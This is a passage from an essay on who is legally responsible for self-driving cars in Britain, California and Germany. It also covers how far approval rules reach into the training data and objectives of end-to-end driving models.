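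When a car drives itself, most of the responsibility moves to a company. In Britain, an authorised self-driving entity must ensure that the car still passes the self-driving test, and the law protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. California sends notices of alleged traffic violations to the manufacturer. Germany divides the duties among the manufacturer, the technical supervisor and the vehicle's keeper, who is liable for injuries even without personal fault.

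A company should not be able to excuse a rolling stop because nobody programmed it, since the company chose the recordings, set the objective and decided that the car was ready. If a regulator had to prove that an engineer intended the behaviour, a company with an end-to-end model would have an advantage over one that wrote its rules in code. Tesla's programmed rolling stop was easy to attribute to its engineers, but a learned one might leave no evidence of intent and would be just as dangerous to pedestrians.

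The approving authority examines the manufacturer's evidence before the car goes on sale and can act on later reports. Approval does not normally make it liable to an injured pedestrian, but it is still accountable to the public for what it accepts. The British minister must publish a yearly assessment of how authorised cars perform, which Parliament can question. The Department for Transport left explainability out of the principles, preferring to deal with it elsewhere. Without some duty to explain failures, an authority may learn that a car failed to yield but not whether the cause was the training recordings, the training objective or a missed detection.

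### How far the law reaches into training

These rules regulate the car's behaviour and the evidence that it is safe. They don't specify which drivers a developer should copy or how much weight a reward function should give to pedestrian safety. The tenth British principle comes closest to regulating training data. It applies when an assessment uses data derived from human drivers, and it requires that the data should represent comparable places and British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules.

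The wording concerns the standard for judging whether a car is safe, but it still matters for a driving model trained on ordinary drivers. If 95 percent of drivers rolled through stop signs, a car that did the same would meet a benchmark based on all drivers and fail one based on law-abiding drivers. The principle would not stop a developer from training on all the recordings and correcting the rolling stops later. The government could extend the principle to training data, but the draft does not clearly do so.

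There are good reasons to leave developers free to choose their training data. An inspector could not realistically check millions of clips, and training on careful driving does not guarantee that a car will drive carefully, as Codevilla and colleagues found in simulation. A rule that covered only data could also reward a company for its paperwork even if its cars passed too close to people.

However, behaviour on a test route may not be enough to judge a learned system. The driver-assistance rules published on EUR-Lex use "shall be designed to" for requirements that an assessor can verify more easily from the design, such as by analysing its control strategies. An engineer can show an assessor the rule that makes a hand-written planner stop at a stop sign, but the maker of an end-to-end model would have to offer other evidence, such as how it selected the recordings, what the reward penalises,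 or what a separate checking layer blocks. An assessor who insisted on that evidence would be examining the training, which no rule explicitly requires.
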